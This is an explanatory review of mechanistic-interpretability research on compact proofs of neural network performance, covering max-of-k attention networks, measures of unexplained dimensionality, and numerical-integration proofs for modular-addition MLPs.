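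They use a cheaper estimate, the "max row-diff" trick. Call the difference between the largest and smallest entry of a row its spread. If a row vector a multiplies a matrix B, then

spread of aB ≤ |a₁| × (spread of B's first row) + |a₂| × (spread of B's second row) + …

The program computes the spread of each row of B once and reuses it for every a. The estimate can be far too high because it ignores cancellation. If a is (1, 1) and the rows of B are (3, 0) and (0, 3), the product is (3, 3), which has no spread, but the estimate is 6. To reduce this error, the program first removes the strongest pieces from each of the four matrices behind the attention table and handles those exactly. For the same network, this lowers the estimate from 7.9 to 5.7. That is three times the true value but still less than one step on the scale of size, and the guarantee falls only slightly, from 70.2% to 67.5%.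 With the decomposition but without the row-difference trick, the guarantee is 28.4%.

Treating the direct path the same way gives 63.3%, and treating both this way gives 61.0%. Without the row-difference trick, the guarantee here falls to 0.0003%, or about 57 of nearly 17 million sequences. These are probably most of the 64 sequences that repeat a single number four times, and so contain no other number to attend to.

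Finally, the "quadratic" variants bound the leftover attention without multiplying its matrices together. This bound is so loose that the guarantee drops to 31.6%, or to 28.3% if the direct path is bounded the same way.

| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Only one number needs the attention | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
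| Sub-cubic | Small numbers get little attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, no mean+diff | The same, with separate worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Low-rank attention | One scale of size | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Low-rank direct path | The last number hardly affects the direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | Both of these | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Quadratic attention | One scale of size, with a cruder error estimate | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
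| Quadratic attention and direct path | The same for both | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The guarantees are averages over the 151 networks, and Gross and colleagues round the operation counts to the nearest power of two. The cubic guarantee varies little between networks, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. The standard deviation is 3.3 points for the sub-cubic proofs and 8 points without the mean+diff trick.

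After the sub-cubic proof, the proofs stop getting shorter. The low-rank and quadratic variants need as many operations as the plain sub-cubic proof, or twice as many, and prove weaker bounds. They look better only in the formulas for how the number of operations grows with the network's size. Low-rank attention replaces v² × d operations with v × d², where v is the vocabulary size and d is the length of the internal vectors. This saves a lot when v is much larger than d, but here v is only twice d, and the extra steps cancel the saving.

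### Longer sequences

The group could not run brute force on all the networks for sequences longer than four numbers. Their other programs have no such limit, so they trained 604 more networks, on sequences of five, ten and twenty numbers, and ran those programs on them.

| Numbers in the sequence | Brute force, operations | Cubic, operations | Cubic, guarantee | Sub-cubic, operations | Sub-cubic, guarantee |
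|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 2²² | 70.5% |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 2²³ | 67.4% |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |

Brute force is infeasible for twenty numbers, but the cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy. The proof is only sixteen times longer for twenty numbers than for four, because a pure sequence of any length contains at most three different numbers and the program only has to track how many copies of each there are.

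The exact accuracy of these networks is unknown, but Gross and colleagues estimated it by sampling at about 99.5% for twenty numbers. The proof's guarantee is about 11 percentage points lower, compared with a gap of 4.6 points for four numbers. One likely reason is that a long sequence can hold many copies of the second-largest number, which together compete with a single copy of the largest. Such sequences are rare, but they are among the pure sequences that the proof has to test, and each failure prevents the proof from counting many ordinary sequences as correct. The mean+diff trick also matters less as the sequences get longer. For twenty numbers, dropping it lowers the sub-cubic guarantee from 56.1% to 48.6%, a much smaller loss than for four.

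Some of the extra networks also had a larger vocabulary of 128 numbers, with ten in each sequence. Doubling the vocabulary made the cubic proof eight times longer, as expected from its growth formula, and lowered its guarantee from 91.4% to 88.2%. The sub-cubic proof became about twice as long and guaranteed 62.2%.

This is good evidence that the shortcut comes from how the networks work and not from an accident of the four-number case. It is weaker evidence about other tasks. Gross and colleagues expect their convexity theorems to apply wherever a one-layer network has to retrieve one element of a sequence, but they tested only finding the largest number. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that Gross and various co-authors have since obtained useful bounds for networks that do modular addition and other group operations.

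### The part that stayed long

In all 102 strategies, the program has to either run the network or multiply out the full copying table for the OV circuit. The researchers found ways to handle attention and the direct path with less computation, but not the OV circuit, so the growth formulas always include a v² × d term. The three tables take similar amounts of work to compute, so eliminating nearly all of the work for two of them saves at most about two thirds of the total, however large the vocabulary becomes.

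The rank-one trick that worked for attention can't work for a copying table, where the largest entry has to be in a different column for every row. In a rank-one table, every row is a multiple of the same row, so the largest entry can only be in one of two columns, depending on whether the multiple is positive or negative. This suits a table that scores numbers by size, where every row should look alike.

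The network also cannot copy perfectly, because it represents the 64 numbers with vectors of length 32, which are too short to hold 64 independent directions. Copying one number therefore always raises or lowers the logits of some others, but it works as long as the number's own logit rises the most. The obvious way to confirm this is to compare every number with every possible answer across all 32 coordinates, which takes v × v × d steps. Gross and colleagues think that anything faster would need a more elaborate geometric algorithm, which they were still analysing when they published.

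The researchers attribute the difficulty partly to their own lack of understanding. They know that the OV circuit copies, but not how it fits 64 numbers into 32 dimensions. There may be an undiscovered pattern in that arrangement that would shorten the proof. Or training may have settled on 64 directions that are just different enough from one another, with no further pattern. In that case no shorter calculation exists, and the researchers already understand the circuit as well as anyone can. The current proof is equally long in both cases, so its length can't be used to tell which is true.

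## How far the evidence links short proofs to understanding

Gross and colleagues conclude that compact proofs "both require and provide" mechanistic understanding, though their abstract qualifies this with the word "seem". Gross later made a stronger claim to Filan, that finding a proof of reasonable size is "understanding-complete", which presumably means that it is as hard as understanding the network. *Evaluating Explanations* also reports the result without the hedge, stating that the experiments show that faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds and more efficient proofs.

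Testing whether shorter proofs contain more understanding requires a measure of understanding other than proof length. Gross did not have one in his February 2024 slides. He proposed there that mechanistic detail is inversely proportional to proof length, and under that definition a shorter proof contains more understanding whatever the experiments show. Co-author Lawrence Chan developed a separate measure for the full paper.

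### Counting what an explanation leaves open

Unexplained dimensionality is the number of free values still needed to describe the network's behaviour in full, assuming everything the explanation claims is true. Gross and colleagues divide each proof's account of the network into white boxes, whose inner structure the proof uses, and black boxes, which it only evaluates. They treat a black box as a table that lists its output for every possible input, so a box that takes one of 64 numbers and returns a pair of numbers counts as 64 × 2 = 128 values. The proof's unexplained dimensionality is the total for all its black boxes.

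Brute force treats the whole network as one black box, a table with 64 logits for each of the 64⁴ sequences. That makes 64⁵ values, or about a billion (2³⁰). The cubic proof needs only separate tables for attention, copying and the direct path, each 64 by 64, and two tables for the effects of position, each 4 by 64. Together these hold 12,800 values, which is consistent with the rounded figure of 2¹⁴ that Gross and colleagues report.

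| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, no mean+diff | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |
| Low-rank attention | 2²² | 2¹² | 67.5% |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 63.3% |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 61.0% |
| Quadratic attention | 2²¹ | 2¹² | 31.6% |
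| Quadratic attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 28.3% |

Gross and colleagues plotted operations against unexplained dimensions for their proofs and found a "suggestive correlation" in which the shorter proofs left less unexplained.

Nearly all of the correlation comes from two drops in the number of operations and unexplained dimensions. Between brute force and the cubic proof, the number of operations falls by a factor of about four million and the number of unexplained dimensions by a factor of more than 65,000. Between the cubic and the sub-cubic proofs, the number of operations falls by a factor of 16 and the number of unexplained dimensions by roughly half. The 100 sub-cubic strategies lie close together in one corner of the graph, so the slope depends mostly on the points for brute force and the cubic proof.

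The proofs in that corner have no clear order. The low-rank attention proof leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the plain sub-cubic proof but takes slightly more operations. Treating the direct path as low-rank too relies on an extra insight, yet the number of unexplained dimensions goes back up to 2¹³. Some of this may be rounding, since Gross and colleagues give each figure to the nearest power of two. With a vocabulary of 128 numbers, the two low-rank proofs both leave 2¹⁴ dimensions unexplained.

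The mean+diff trick uses a fact about what these networks learned and doubles the guarantee, but it changes neither the length of the proof nor the number of unexplained dimensions. Someone who looked only at those two figures would not notice that the proof with the trick uses an extra fact about the networks.

Proof length can also change while the unexplained dimensionality stays about the same. The cubic proof is sixteen times longer for sequences of twenty numbers than for sequences of four, but its unexplained dimensionality is still about 2¹⁴. The researchers understand these networks in the same way but have more to check, so comparing lengths is only fair between proofs about the same task.

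### How much of the relation is built in

Gross and colleagues describe unexplained dimensionality as the degrees of freedom that a proof has to check by brute enumeration. Proof length is the work of doing that enumeration and combining the results. A proof with a billion values to look up has to be long, so some correlation between the two was certain before anyone ran an experiment. This is an inference from the definitions and the published table, but it applies to the largest drop in the data, from brute force to the cubic proof.

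The two quantities are distinct, though. The program that stores the five tables but still checks all 16,777,216 sequences would leave the same 12,800 values unexplained as the cubic proof, but it would take about 2³³ operations instead of 2²⁵. The cubic proof is shorter because the researchers worked out that they only had to test the pure sequences, an insight that affects proof length but not the dimension count.

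The same program raises doubt about whether unexplained dimensionality measures understanding at all. Anyone can split a one-layer attention network, trained or random, into these five tables, so the fall from 2³⁰ to 2¹⁴ reflects knowledge of the network's design, not of what it learned. The count can go even lower without any knowledge of what the network learned. Its 8,320 weights completely determine its behaviour, so someone who knows only the design and treats every weight as a value to look up has about 2¹³ free values left, as few as in most of the sub-cubic proofs. The count depends heavily on how one divides the computation into boxes.

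A separate problem is that the experiment doesn't directly test whether short proofs require understanding. The people who wrote the 102 strategies had already reverse-engineered the network, and there was no comparison group, such as an automated search for short proofs with no explanation to guide it. No theorem rules out finding short proofs that way. The indirect evidence is a single case. The group got stuck on the copying table, which was also the part they understood least, as one would expect if short proofs require understanding.

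A proof's grade also depends on the prover's technique. Gross told Filan that a proof has to explain both how an idealised network could get the right answer and why the real network is close enough to the ideal. He called the second part "fiddly" and somewhat lacking in insight, and compared it to the statistical tests at the end of an experiment, which look much the same whatever the hypothesis. The methods his group devised for the largest-number task worked unchanged on networks that do modular addition and other group operations. Such general methods make proofs easier to write, but they complicate the grading. The row-difference trick is ordinary algebra, yet it more than doubles the guarantee of the low-rank attention proof. Two researchers with the same understanding of the network would get very different grades if only one of them knew the trick.

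### One explanation, 151 networks

Gross and colleagues have better evidence for the narrower claim that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. They held the proof length fixed here by running the same program on every network.

The explanation is that attention follows a single scale of size. If this were exactly true, the first component of the attention table's singular value decomposition would be the whole table. In the real networks, the first component is on average about 620 times as strong as the second, with a standard deviation of 130. A higher ratio means the explanation is more faithful to that network. Gross and colleagues plotted this ratio against the tightness of the bound and found that networks with higher ratios tend to have tighter bounds.

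The trend is clearest for proofs that use the "svd" method of bounding the leftover attention. The fitted line for sequences of four numbers is

tightness = 0.44 + 0.00020 × ratio

with an R² of 0.41, so differences in the ratio account for about 41% of the variation in tightness between networks. The effect is modest. Raising the ratio by one standard deviation raises the predicted tightness by about 0.026. The trend has the same direction in the other four settings, with more scatter in three of them:

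| Numbers in the sequence | Vocabulary | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 128 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 64 | 0.22 |

Part of this relation is also built in. The "svd" method removes the first piece of the attention table and allows for an error of √2 times the strength of the strongest remaining piece. That is roughly the second piece of the original table, whose strength is also the denominator of the ratio. The strength of the first piece varies by only about 5% between networks, while that of the second varies by more than 20%, so a low ratio mostly means a strong second piece. This makes the allowance for error larger, which should weaken the bound.

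Still, a method for grading explanations should give lower scores where the explanation leaves more out, as the proofs do, and the usual tests might not. Gross told Filan he thinks that replacing the attention table with its first piece slightly improves the network's accuracy. If so, an ablation test would give the single-scale explanation a perfect score in every network. The experiment can't show whether the proofs' scores track depth of understanding, because the explanation was the same sentence in all 151 cases and only the networks differed.

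### Why more understanding goes with looser bounds

In the table above, proofs that use more understanding of the network generally have looser bounds. Brute force uses none and is exact, the cubic proof uses one insight and guarantees 95.3%, and the proofs that use the full account of the network guarantee 70% or less. One might expect the opposite if faithful explanations tighten bounds, and the group present this as a puzzle in their NeurIPS slides.

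They answer that the data show Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when one pools the groups. If the best students in a school take a hard exam and the others take an easy one, students who know more get higher marks on each exam, but the students who know most may have the lowest marks in the school. The limit on proof length corresponds to the exam. Among proofs of similar length, those that make better use of the network's structure give better bounds, as when the mean+diff trick doubles the guarantee. But researchers only need a lot of understanding when they try to write a very short proof, and very short proofs have loose bounds.

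Gross and colleagues explain the looseness of the bounds in terms of compression. Unless a network can be compressed without loss, a shorter account has to discard more of what the network does, however good the account is. They also say, in the same appendix, that poor bounds suggest gaps in our understanding, and that they expect the bounds to improve as the field matures. Both statements can be true, but they lead to different judgments of a guarantee of 70.2%. The missing 30 points could be unavoidable in a proof with two million steps, or they could come from gaps in the researchers' understanding.

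Settling this would require knowing the best bound that any proof of that length could achieve. Gross told Filan that bounds should be compared with this optimum rather than with the true accuracy, but nobody has worked it out.

Filan suggested a simpler score. On a graph of bound against proof length, it would be the share of the area above the baseline of no understanding that lies under the curve of the best proofs. Gross had not calculated it but thought the proofs for the largest-number task would capture a significant share. The published averages allow a rough estimate, but it depends on the scale used for length, a choice that has nothing to do with the network. On a linear scale, the proofs capture about 91% of the area. The cubic proof, which takes less than a millionth of the brute-force work, accounts for practically all of that, and the sub-cubic proofs add nothing visible. On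 a logarithmic scale starting from a single operation, the share is about half.

Gross prefers to score faithfulness and depth separately, measuring how faithful an explanation is by the tightness of the bound and how deep it is by the growth rate of the proof. Running a network on a dataset takes work proportional to the number of weights times the number of data points. His target for a deep explanation is a proof whose length grows only with their sum, as it would if one read the weights once and the data once. By this standard the low-rank proofs are deeper than the plain sub-cubic ones, which agrees with the intuition that a scale of size is a real part of the mechanism. They are not deeper when measured by the number of operations, because they save none at this size.

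He said that, taken literally, the measure rates current work in mechanistic interpretability as "horrible", barely better than brute force. For a language model, he expects that one could shorten a proof a little by merging inputs that differ only in the capitalisation of a word, since the network treats them alike, and still keep a useful bound. He thinks most explanations more complicated than that would destroy the bound. If he is right, a trivial observation about capital letters would currently score higher than an explanation of how a model does something interesting.

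### What the proofs taught the people who wrote them

The claim that compact proofs provide understanding rests on a few examples. In one, Gross and colleagues point out that replacing every row of the direct-path table with the average row weakens the bound only slightly, which implies that the last number hardly affects the direct path. They already knew this, since it is visible in a picture of the table and was their reason for using the mean+diff trick. The proof confirmed it and put a limit on how wrong it could be, which a picture cannot do.

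They also tried working in the other direction, running all the strategies on a network and using the one that gave the tightest bound to infer something about the network. Some strategies subtract an average from a matrix before estimating the error. If subtracting the average helps with the direct path, the vectors for different numbers must share a strong common component that the unembedding matrix does not filter out. If it helps with the leftover attention, the matrices must contain common structure after the program has removed their strongest pieces. In the network they studied most closely, subtracting the average only lowers the estimate of the leftover from 5.67 to 5.66, so almost no common structure remains.

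A computer can make this kind of inference for every network without anyone looking at pictures. But the inference can only reveal structure that somebody thought of when writing the strategies, and there is often a more direct way to look. Gross and colleagues, for example, also calculated the average of the leftover attention itself and found it to be tiny.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" concedes in its conclusion that its proofs did not lead to "qualitatively novel insights". For the task it studies, the evidence better supports the claim that short proofs confirm understanding than the claim that they provide it. Jason Gross gave Daniel Filan a stronger example of proofs providing understanding, from work on modular addition. A bound stayed loose, and he realised that he did not understand a part of the network he thought he had explained.

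## Nonlinear layers: replacing enumeration by an integral

The networks that do modular addition have a multilayer perceptron (MLP), unlike the networks that find the largest number. Gross discovered that the MLP was the part he had not understood. He told Filan that MLP layers are the hardest part of a network to compress.

An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Each number between the two matrices belongs to one neuron. The function here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

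Without ReLU between them, we could replace the two matrices, or any longer chain, with their product, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) notes that a chain of k matrices, each with m rows and m columns, then reduces to a single matrix with m² entries, whereas all k × m² entries still matter if ReLU comes between the matrices.

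Once we know which neurons are positive, the others output zero and the rest of the layer is linear. But which neurons are positive depends on the input. A layer with 512 neurons allows up to 2⁵¹² combinations, and the obvious way to find out which ones occur is to run every input. Gross thinks multiplying out matrices is feasible even in a large network, but he agreed with Filan that with a nonlinearity between the matrices, the job takes about as much computation as brute force.

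### Reading everything once

Yip and colleagues aimed for time proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, which is Gross's target for a deep explanation. Brute force takes time proportional to the product of the two numbers. The MLP in their network has 131,072 weights and there are 3,481 inputs, so the sum is about 135,000 and the product is about 456 million.

They describe W + n as the information-theoretic limit because reading every weight and every input once takes roughly that long. A checker that skips a weight can't rule out that the weight is large enough to ruin the network's answers. Doing better would require knowing in advance that some part of the network doesn't need checking.

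Gross pointed out to Filan that there could still be more to understand after finding a proof at this limit. Most of the checker's time would go into confirming that the weights match the explanation, so a deeper insight into how the algorithm solves the task would no longer shorten the proof much. Proof length would then no longer distinguish a good explanation from a better one.

### Slicing a pizza

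The network adds two numbers modulo 59, so the correct output for 40 and 30 is 11. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a similar network for addition modulo 113 and found that it places the numbers around circles and adds their angles, much as one adds hours on a clock. Adding angles this way requires multiplying coordinates, which that network could do using attention.

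*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains networks with constant attention, which can't multiply two inputs in this way. These networks average the two points instead.

On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, which is half their sum. The midpoint between 12 and 4 lies in the same direction, and their sum is 16, which is also 4 on the clock. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 16, but their midpoint lies in the direction of 8, opposite 2. All pairs with the same sum on the clock have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The points closest to each line form two opposite slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues named the method the "pizza" algorithm.

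To get from the midpoint to the answer, the network has to double the angle. Opposite midpoints therefore have to give the same answer. On a 12-hour clock, for example, twice 2 is 4, and twice 8 is 16, which is also 4. A linear layer can't do this, because reversing its input reverses its output.

The network for addition modulo 59 places each number on several circles. On each circle, the number a is at the angle ka, where k is 2π/59 times a whole number called the frequency. The algorithm has four steps.

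1. Place a at the point (cos ka, sin ka) and b at (cos kb, sin kb).
2. Average the two points. The midpoint lies at a distance of |cos(k(a−b)/2)| from the centre, either at the angle k(a+b)/2 or exactly opposite it.
3. Double the midpoint's angle and keep its distance. In both cases the new angle is k(a+b).
4. Score every possible answer c by |cos(k(a−b)/2)| × cos k(a+b−c), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

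The method is weak when the distance |cos(k(a−b)/2)| is close to zero. On the clock face, 5 and 11 also add to 4, but they lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. Using several circles helps, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on the others. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a network to one circle, it was right on 32.8% of inputs, and with three circles it was right on 91.4%.

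Steps 1, 2 and 4 are linear, so the MLP has to perform step 3. Both earlier studies confirmed this by running the network on inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that the expected sines and cosines explained more than 90% of the variance in what the final matrix reads from the MLP. Zhong and colleagues compared their formula with the network's logits for every pair of inputs and every answer. This is good evidence that the layer doubles the angle, but it doesn't show how. Yip and colleagues point out that it also compresses nothing, since checking the claim still requires running the layer on every input, as in brute force.

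### Each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase

Yip and colleagues closely studied one network that has 512 neurons and attention fixed at ½, and that answers all 3,481 inputs correctly. Everything before ReLU is linear and merges into one table, which lists how strongly each number raises or lowers each neuron's input. Apart from a small contribution that bypasses the MLP, everything after ReLU merges into a second table, which lists how strongly each neuron raises the logit of each answer.

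In these tables, almost every neuron follows a simple wave. As the number a runs from 0 to 58, its effect on neuron i rises and falls like cos(ka + φᵢ), where the phase φᵢ sets where the peaks lie. The neuron's effect on the answer c follows a wave of the same frequency, cos(kc + ψᵢ), with its own phase ψᵢ. For most neurons, a single frequency explains more than 96% of the variance on the input side and more than 98% on the output side. The 512 neurons fall into four groups, with frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

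The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. At frequency 12, the relation ψᵢ = 2φᵢ fits with an R² above 0.99. The phases in each group also cover the whole circle.

The neurons' parameters had looked patternless before. The poster *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, by Yip, Agrawal and Gross, shows part of the raw formula for one network, a list of more than forty terms such as ReLU(0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253). Given the doubled phase, three numbers (a frequency, a phase and a size) describe each neuron fairly well, replacing its 118 numbers in the two tables.

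### From a sum over neurons to an integral

A neuron receives the average of cos(ka + φᵢ) and cos(kb + φᵢ), which equals cos(k(a−b)/2) × cos(k(a+b)/2 + φᵢ). The first factor is the same for every neuron with this frequency, so its size can move outside the ReLU. If we leave it out, neuron i contributes this much to the logit of answer c:

wᵢ × ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φᵢ)] × cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

Here wᵢ combines the sizes of the neuron's input and output weights. The network adds up these contributions over all neurons in the group. With ever more neurons whose phases fill the circle evenly, the sum would approach an integral over φ, which Yip and colleagues could solve exactly:

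∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos k(a+b−c)

The integral runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score in step 4, apart from the constant 2/3 and the factor we left out.

To derive the 2/3, we replace φ with θ = φ + k(a+b)/2. The limits of the integral don't change, because a full circle is the same wherever one starts. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − k(a+b−c)), and the integral splits into two terms:

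cos k(a+b−c) × ∫ ReLU[cos θ] cos 2θ dθ + sin k(a+b−c) × ∫ ReLU[cos θ] sin 2θ dθ

The second term is zero because the values at θ and −θ cancel. In the first, ReLU removes the half of the circle where cos θ is negative, so only the range from −π/2 to π/2 remains:

∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ = ½ ∫ (cos θ + cos 3θ) dθ = ½ (2 − 2/3) = 2/3

If the factor cos(k(a−b)/2) is negative, the neurons on the other half of the circle are active instead. The result is the same, because half a turn changes the sign of cos θ but not of cos 2θ.

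The change of variable moves everything that depends on a, b and c out of the integral and leaves a constant that only has to be positive. Gross told Filan that the argument therefore depends little on which nonlinear function the network uses. It also inspired the symmetry argument that Wu and colleagues used for other groups.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, ran an experiment that supports this. They trained a ReLU network to add modulo 23 and found the same doubled phases. Then they replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. With |x|, x² or x⁴, the network was still right every time. With x or x³, for which the constant in the derivation is zero, accuracy fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers.

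### One rectangle per neuron

A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it only approximates the integral. Yip and colleagues argue that the layer does this by adding up the areas of narrow rectangles under a curve, one for each neuron.

Suppose a + b and c are both 0, so that c is the correct answer. The curve is then ReLU[cos φ] cos 2φ. It has a hump in the middle with an area of 0.94, and a dip below the axis on each side, with a total area of 0.28 for the two dips. The curve is zero over the other half of the circle. The hump's area minus the dips' area is about 0.67, or 2/3.

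The rectangles sit side by side around the circle, one per neuron, in order of phase. Each has width wᵢ, rescaled so that the widths add up to 2π, and its height is the value of the curve at φᵢ. Changing a, b or c changes the curve and the heights but not the widths or phases, which come from the weights.

Yip and colleagues use this to bound the error without running any inputs. They first split ReLU(x) into the sum of x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 part is linear, so it can be summarised in a table with a column for each number. This part adds nothing to the integral, so only the |x|/2 part needs to be checked.

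The curve for this part is never steeper than 2 in the paper's units, for any a, b and c. At a distance x from the neuron's phase, it can therefore differ from the rectangle's height by at most 2x. Adding up these maximum differences over all rectangles gives a limit on the total error. The calculation uses only the widths and phases, so one pass through the neurons covers all 205,379 combinations of two inputs and an answer.

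Two refinements tighten the bound. The |x|/2 curve repeats after half a circle, so folding the two halves of the circle together makes the rectangles half as wide. The researchers also try different starting points for the row of rectangles and keep the one that gives the lowest bound. They then add an allowance for the output phases not being exactly twice the input phases.

The table gives the error as a share of the integral's average size. A bound of 100% would be no better than assuming the layer outputs zero. The last row comes from an appendix, where Yip and colleagues repeat the calculation for the full ReLU.

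| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error, by running all inputs | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved bound, \|x\|/2 part | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |
| Proved bound, whole of ReLU | 130% | 87% | 94% | 80% |

The measured errors strongly support the integral as a description of what the layer computes, while the proved bounds support it much less. The bounds for the |x|/2 part are below 100% at all four frequencies, but for the whole of ReLU the bound is vacuous at frequency 12 and nearly vacuous at the other three. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to the x/2 part, which adds nothing to the integral and so halves the baseline relative to the curve.

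These bounds also apply to only one part of the logits, not to accuracy. Gross told Filan that the integral reduces the proof's length to roughly the number of parameters plus the number of data points. That is right for the error calculation, but an appendix to the paper lists what a full proof would still need. Nobody has written a fast check that the weights follow the pattern of frequencies and phases, or a bound on the smaller terms that the analysis leaves out, such as the neurons' biases. The compact proof therefore covers the central step of the algorithm, but not yet the whole network.

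### What the linear half does

The x/2 part adds nothing to the integral, but it affects the output. Yip and colleagues noticed this when they fitted formulas to the network's logits. The pizza formula from step 4 gave an R² of 0.86. The clock formula, which is the same without the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)|, gave 0.98, even though this network was supposed to use the pizza algorithm. When they looked only at the |x|/2 part, the pizza formula gave 0.99 and the clock formula gave 0.85.

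The explanation lies in a weaker second wave in each neuron, usually at double the main frequency. Neurons of frequency 12, for example, also respond slightly at frequency 24. The phase of this second wave is about twice the phase of the main one, plus half a turn. Its contribution to the logit of c is proportional to

−cos k(a−b) × cos k(a+b−c)

When a and b lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, the pizza score is close to zero but −cos k(a−b) is close to 1. This term therefore supports the right answer where the main algorithm is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had found extra circles that could compensate in this way, but thought these circles played no significant role in the final predictions.

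This correction is a discovery about a network that researchers believed they had already explained, but it came from comparing formulas with the logits on all inputs and did not use the proof.

### The other 150 networks

Yip and colleagues trained 150 more networks from different random seeds to see whether the pattern was an accident. Including the original, 100 of the 151 networks had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron except those dominated by a constant term. In another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons failed to match.

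In 78 of the 100 networks, the doubled phase held at every main frequency with an R² above 0.9. The 100 networks had 358 groups of neurons, one for each main frequency in each network. In 295 groups (82%), every measured error was below 0.1, compared with an average integral size of 0.85. For these 295 groups, the median bound on the integration error was 0.40, or 47% of that average size, and 99% of the bounds were below 0.85.

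Numerical integration is therefore common in networks of this kind, but not universal. The researchers report the success rate of the bounds only for groups where running all the inputs had already shown that the approximation was good, so the rate is less impressive than it looks. It still shows that the same method of proof works on many networks without new analysis for each one.

### Why the network's points work so well

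The proved error at frequency 12 is fourteen times the measured one. About 16 of the 70 percentage points come from the allowance for inexact phases, and the rest from the widths and positions of the rectangles around the circle. If the rectangles were equally wide and each lay exactly over its phase, the same method would bound this part at about 10%. The trained network's phases are unevenly spaced, so many rectangles lie some distance from the phases that set their heights.

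These misplacements hardly hurt the real network, because an overestimate in one part of the circle offsets an underestimate in another. The proof, however, adds the errors as if they all went in the same direction. Gross told Filan that he knows which points the network has chosen, but not how they give such a good approximation. Yip and colleagues write that they would like to account for neighbouring errors that cancel, but don't know how to compute the effect efficiently.

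The phases aren't evenly spaced. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Evenly spaced phases would have a standard deviation of zero. Points scattered at random around a circle would have gaps with about the same mean and standard deviation as these, although Yip and colleagues call the spacing roughly uniform.

Random phases can be enough if the layer is wide. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) studies a similar ReLU network, in which each neuron's two inputs have separate random phases and the output phase is their sum. It proves that the probability of the network giving the right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. But the group at frequency 12 has only about 116 neurons. A rough calculation suggests that this many equal rectangles at random phases would typically miss the integral by about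 a quarter of its average size, whereas the trained network misses by about 5%.

He et al. partly explain this. They analysed an idealised network with x² in place of ReLU and showed that the unwanted terms cancel within each frequency group if the averages of sin 2φ, cos 2φ, sin 4φ and cos 4φ are zero. The phases φ can satisfy this without being evenly spaced. In their trained ReLU network, these averages were close to zero.

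This also suggests a way to tighten the proof. Computing each average takes one pass through the neurons, and for the |x|/2 part of ReLU, the same averages should account for most of the possible error. A bound based on them, with an allowance for the smaller terms, would probably be much closer to the measured error and still take time proportional to the number of neurons. Yip and colleagues did not try this. If it works, some of the looseness in their bound came from the proof method, not from a gap in their understanding of the network.

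Such a bound would confirm that the errors cancel but would not explain how training makes them cancel. He et al. show that when the initial weights are small, each neuron at first develops independently, and its output phase moves towards twice its input phase. This explains the doubled phases and their random-looking spread. But neurons that developed independently throughout training would balance one another only as well as expected by chance, and the neurons in Yip et al.'s network seem to do several times better.

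## Judging rival explanations of the same network

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Researchers who trained similar networks on other groups disagree about how the networks work. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks turn the operations into matrices and multiply them. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication.

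In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (released in October 2024 and published at ICLR 2025), Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation and used compact proofs to compare it with the other two. Comparing explanations is probably the most practical use of the measure so far, because it requires only a ranking rather than an absolute score.

### Combining rearrangements

All three teams studied S₅, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects in five places, including the one that moves nothing. Doing rearrangement y and then rearrangement x has the same effect as a single rearrangement, written xy. For example, if y moves the object in place 5 to place 3, and x moves the object in place 3 to place 1, then xy moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Reversing the order gives yx, which is usually different from xy.

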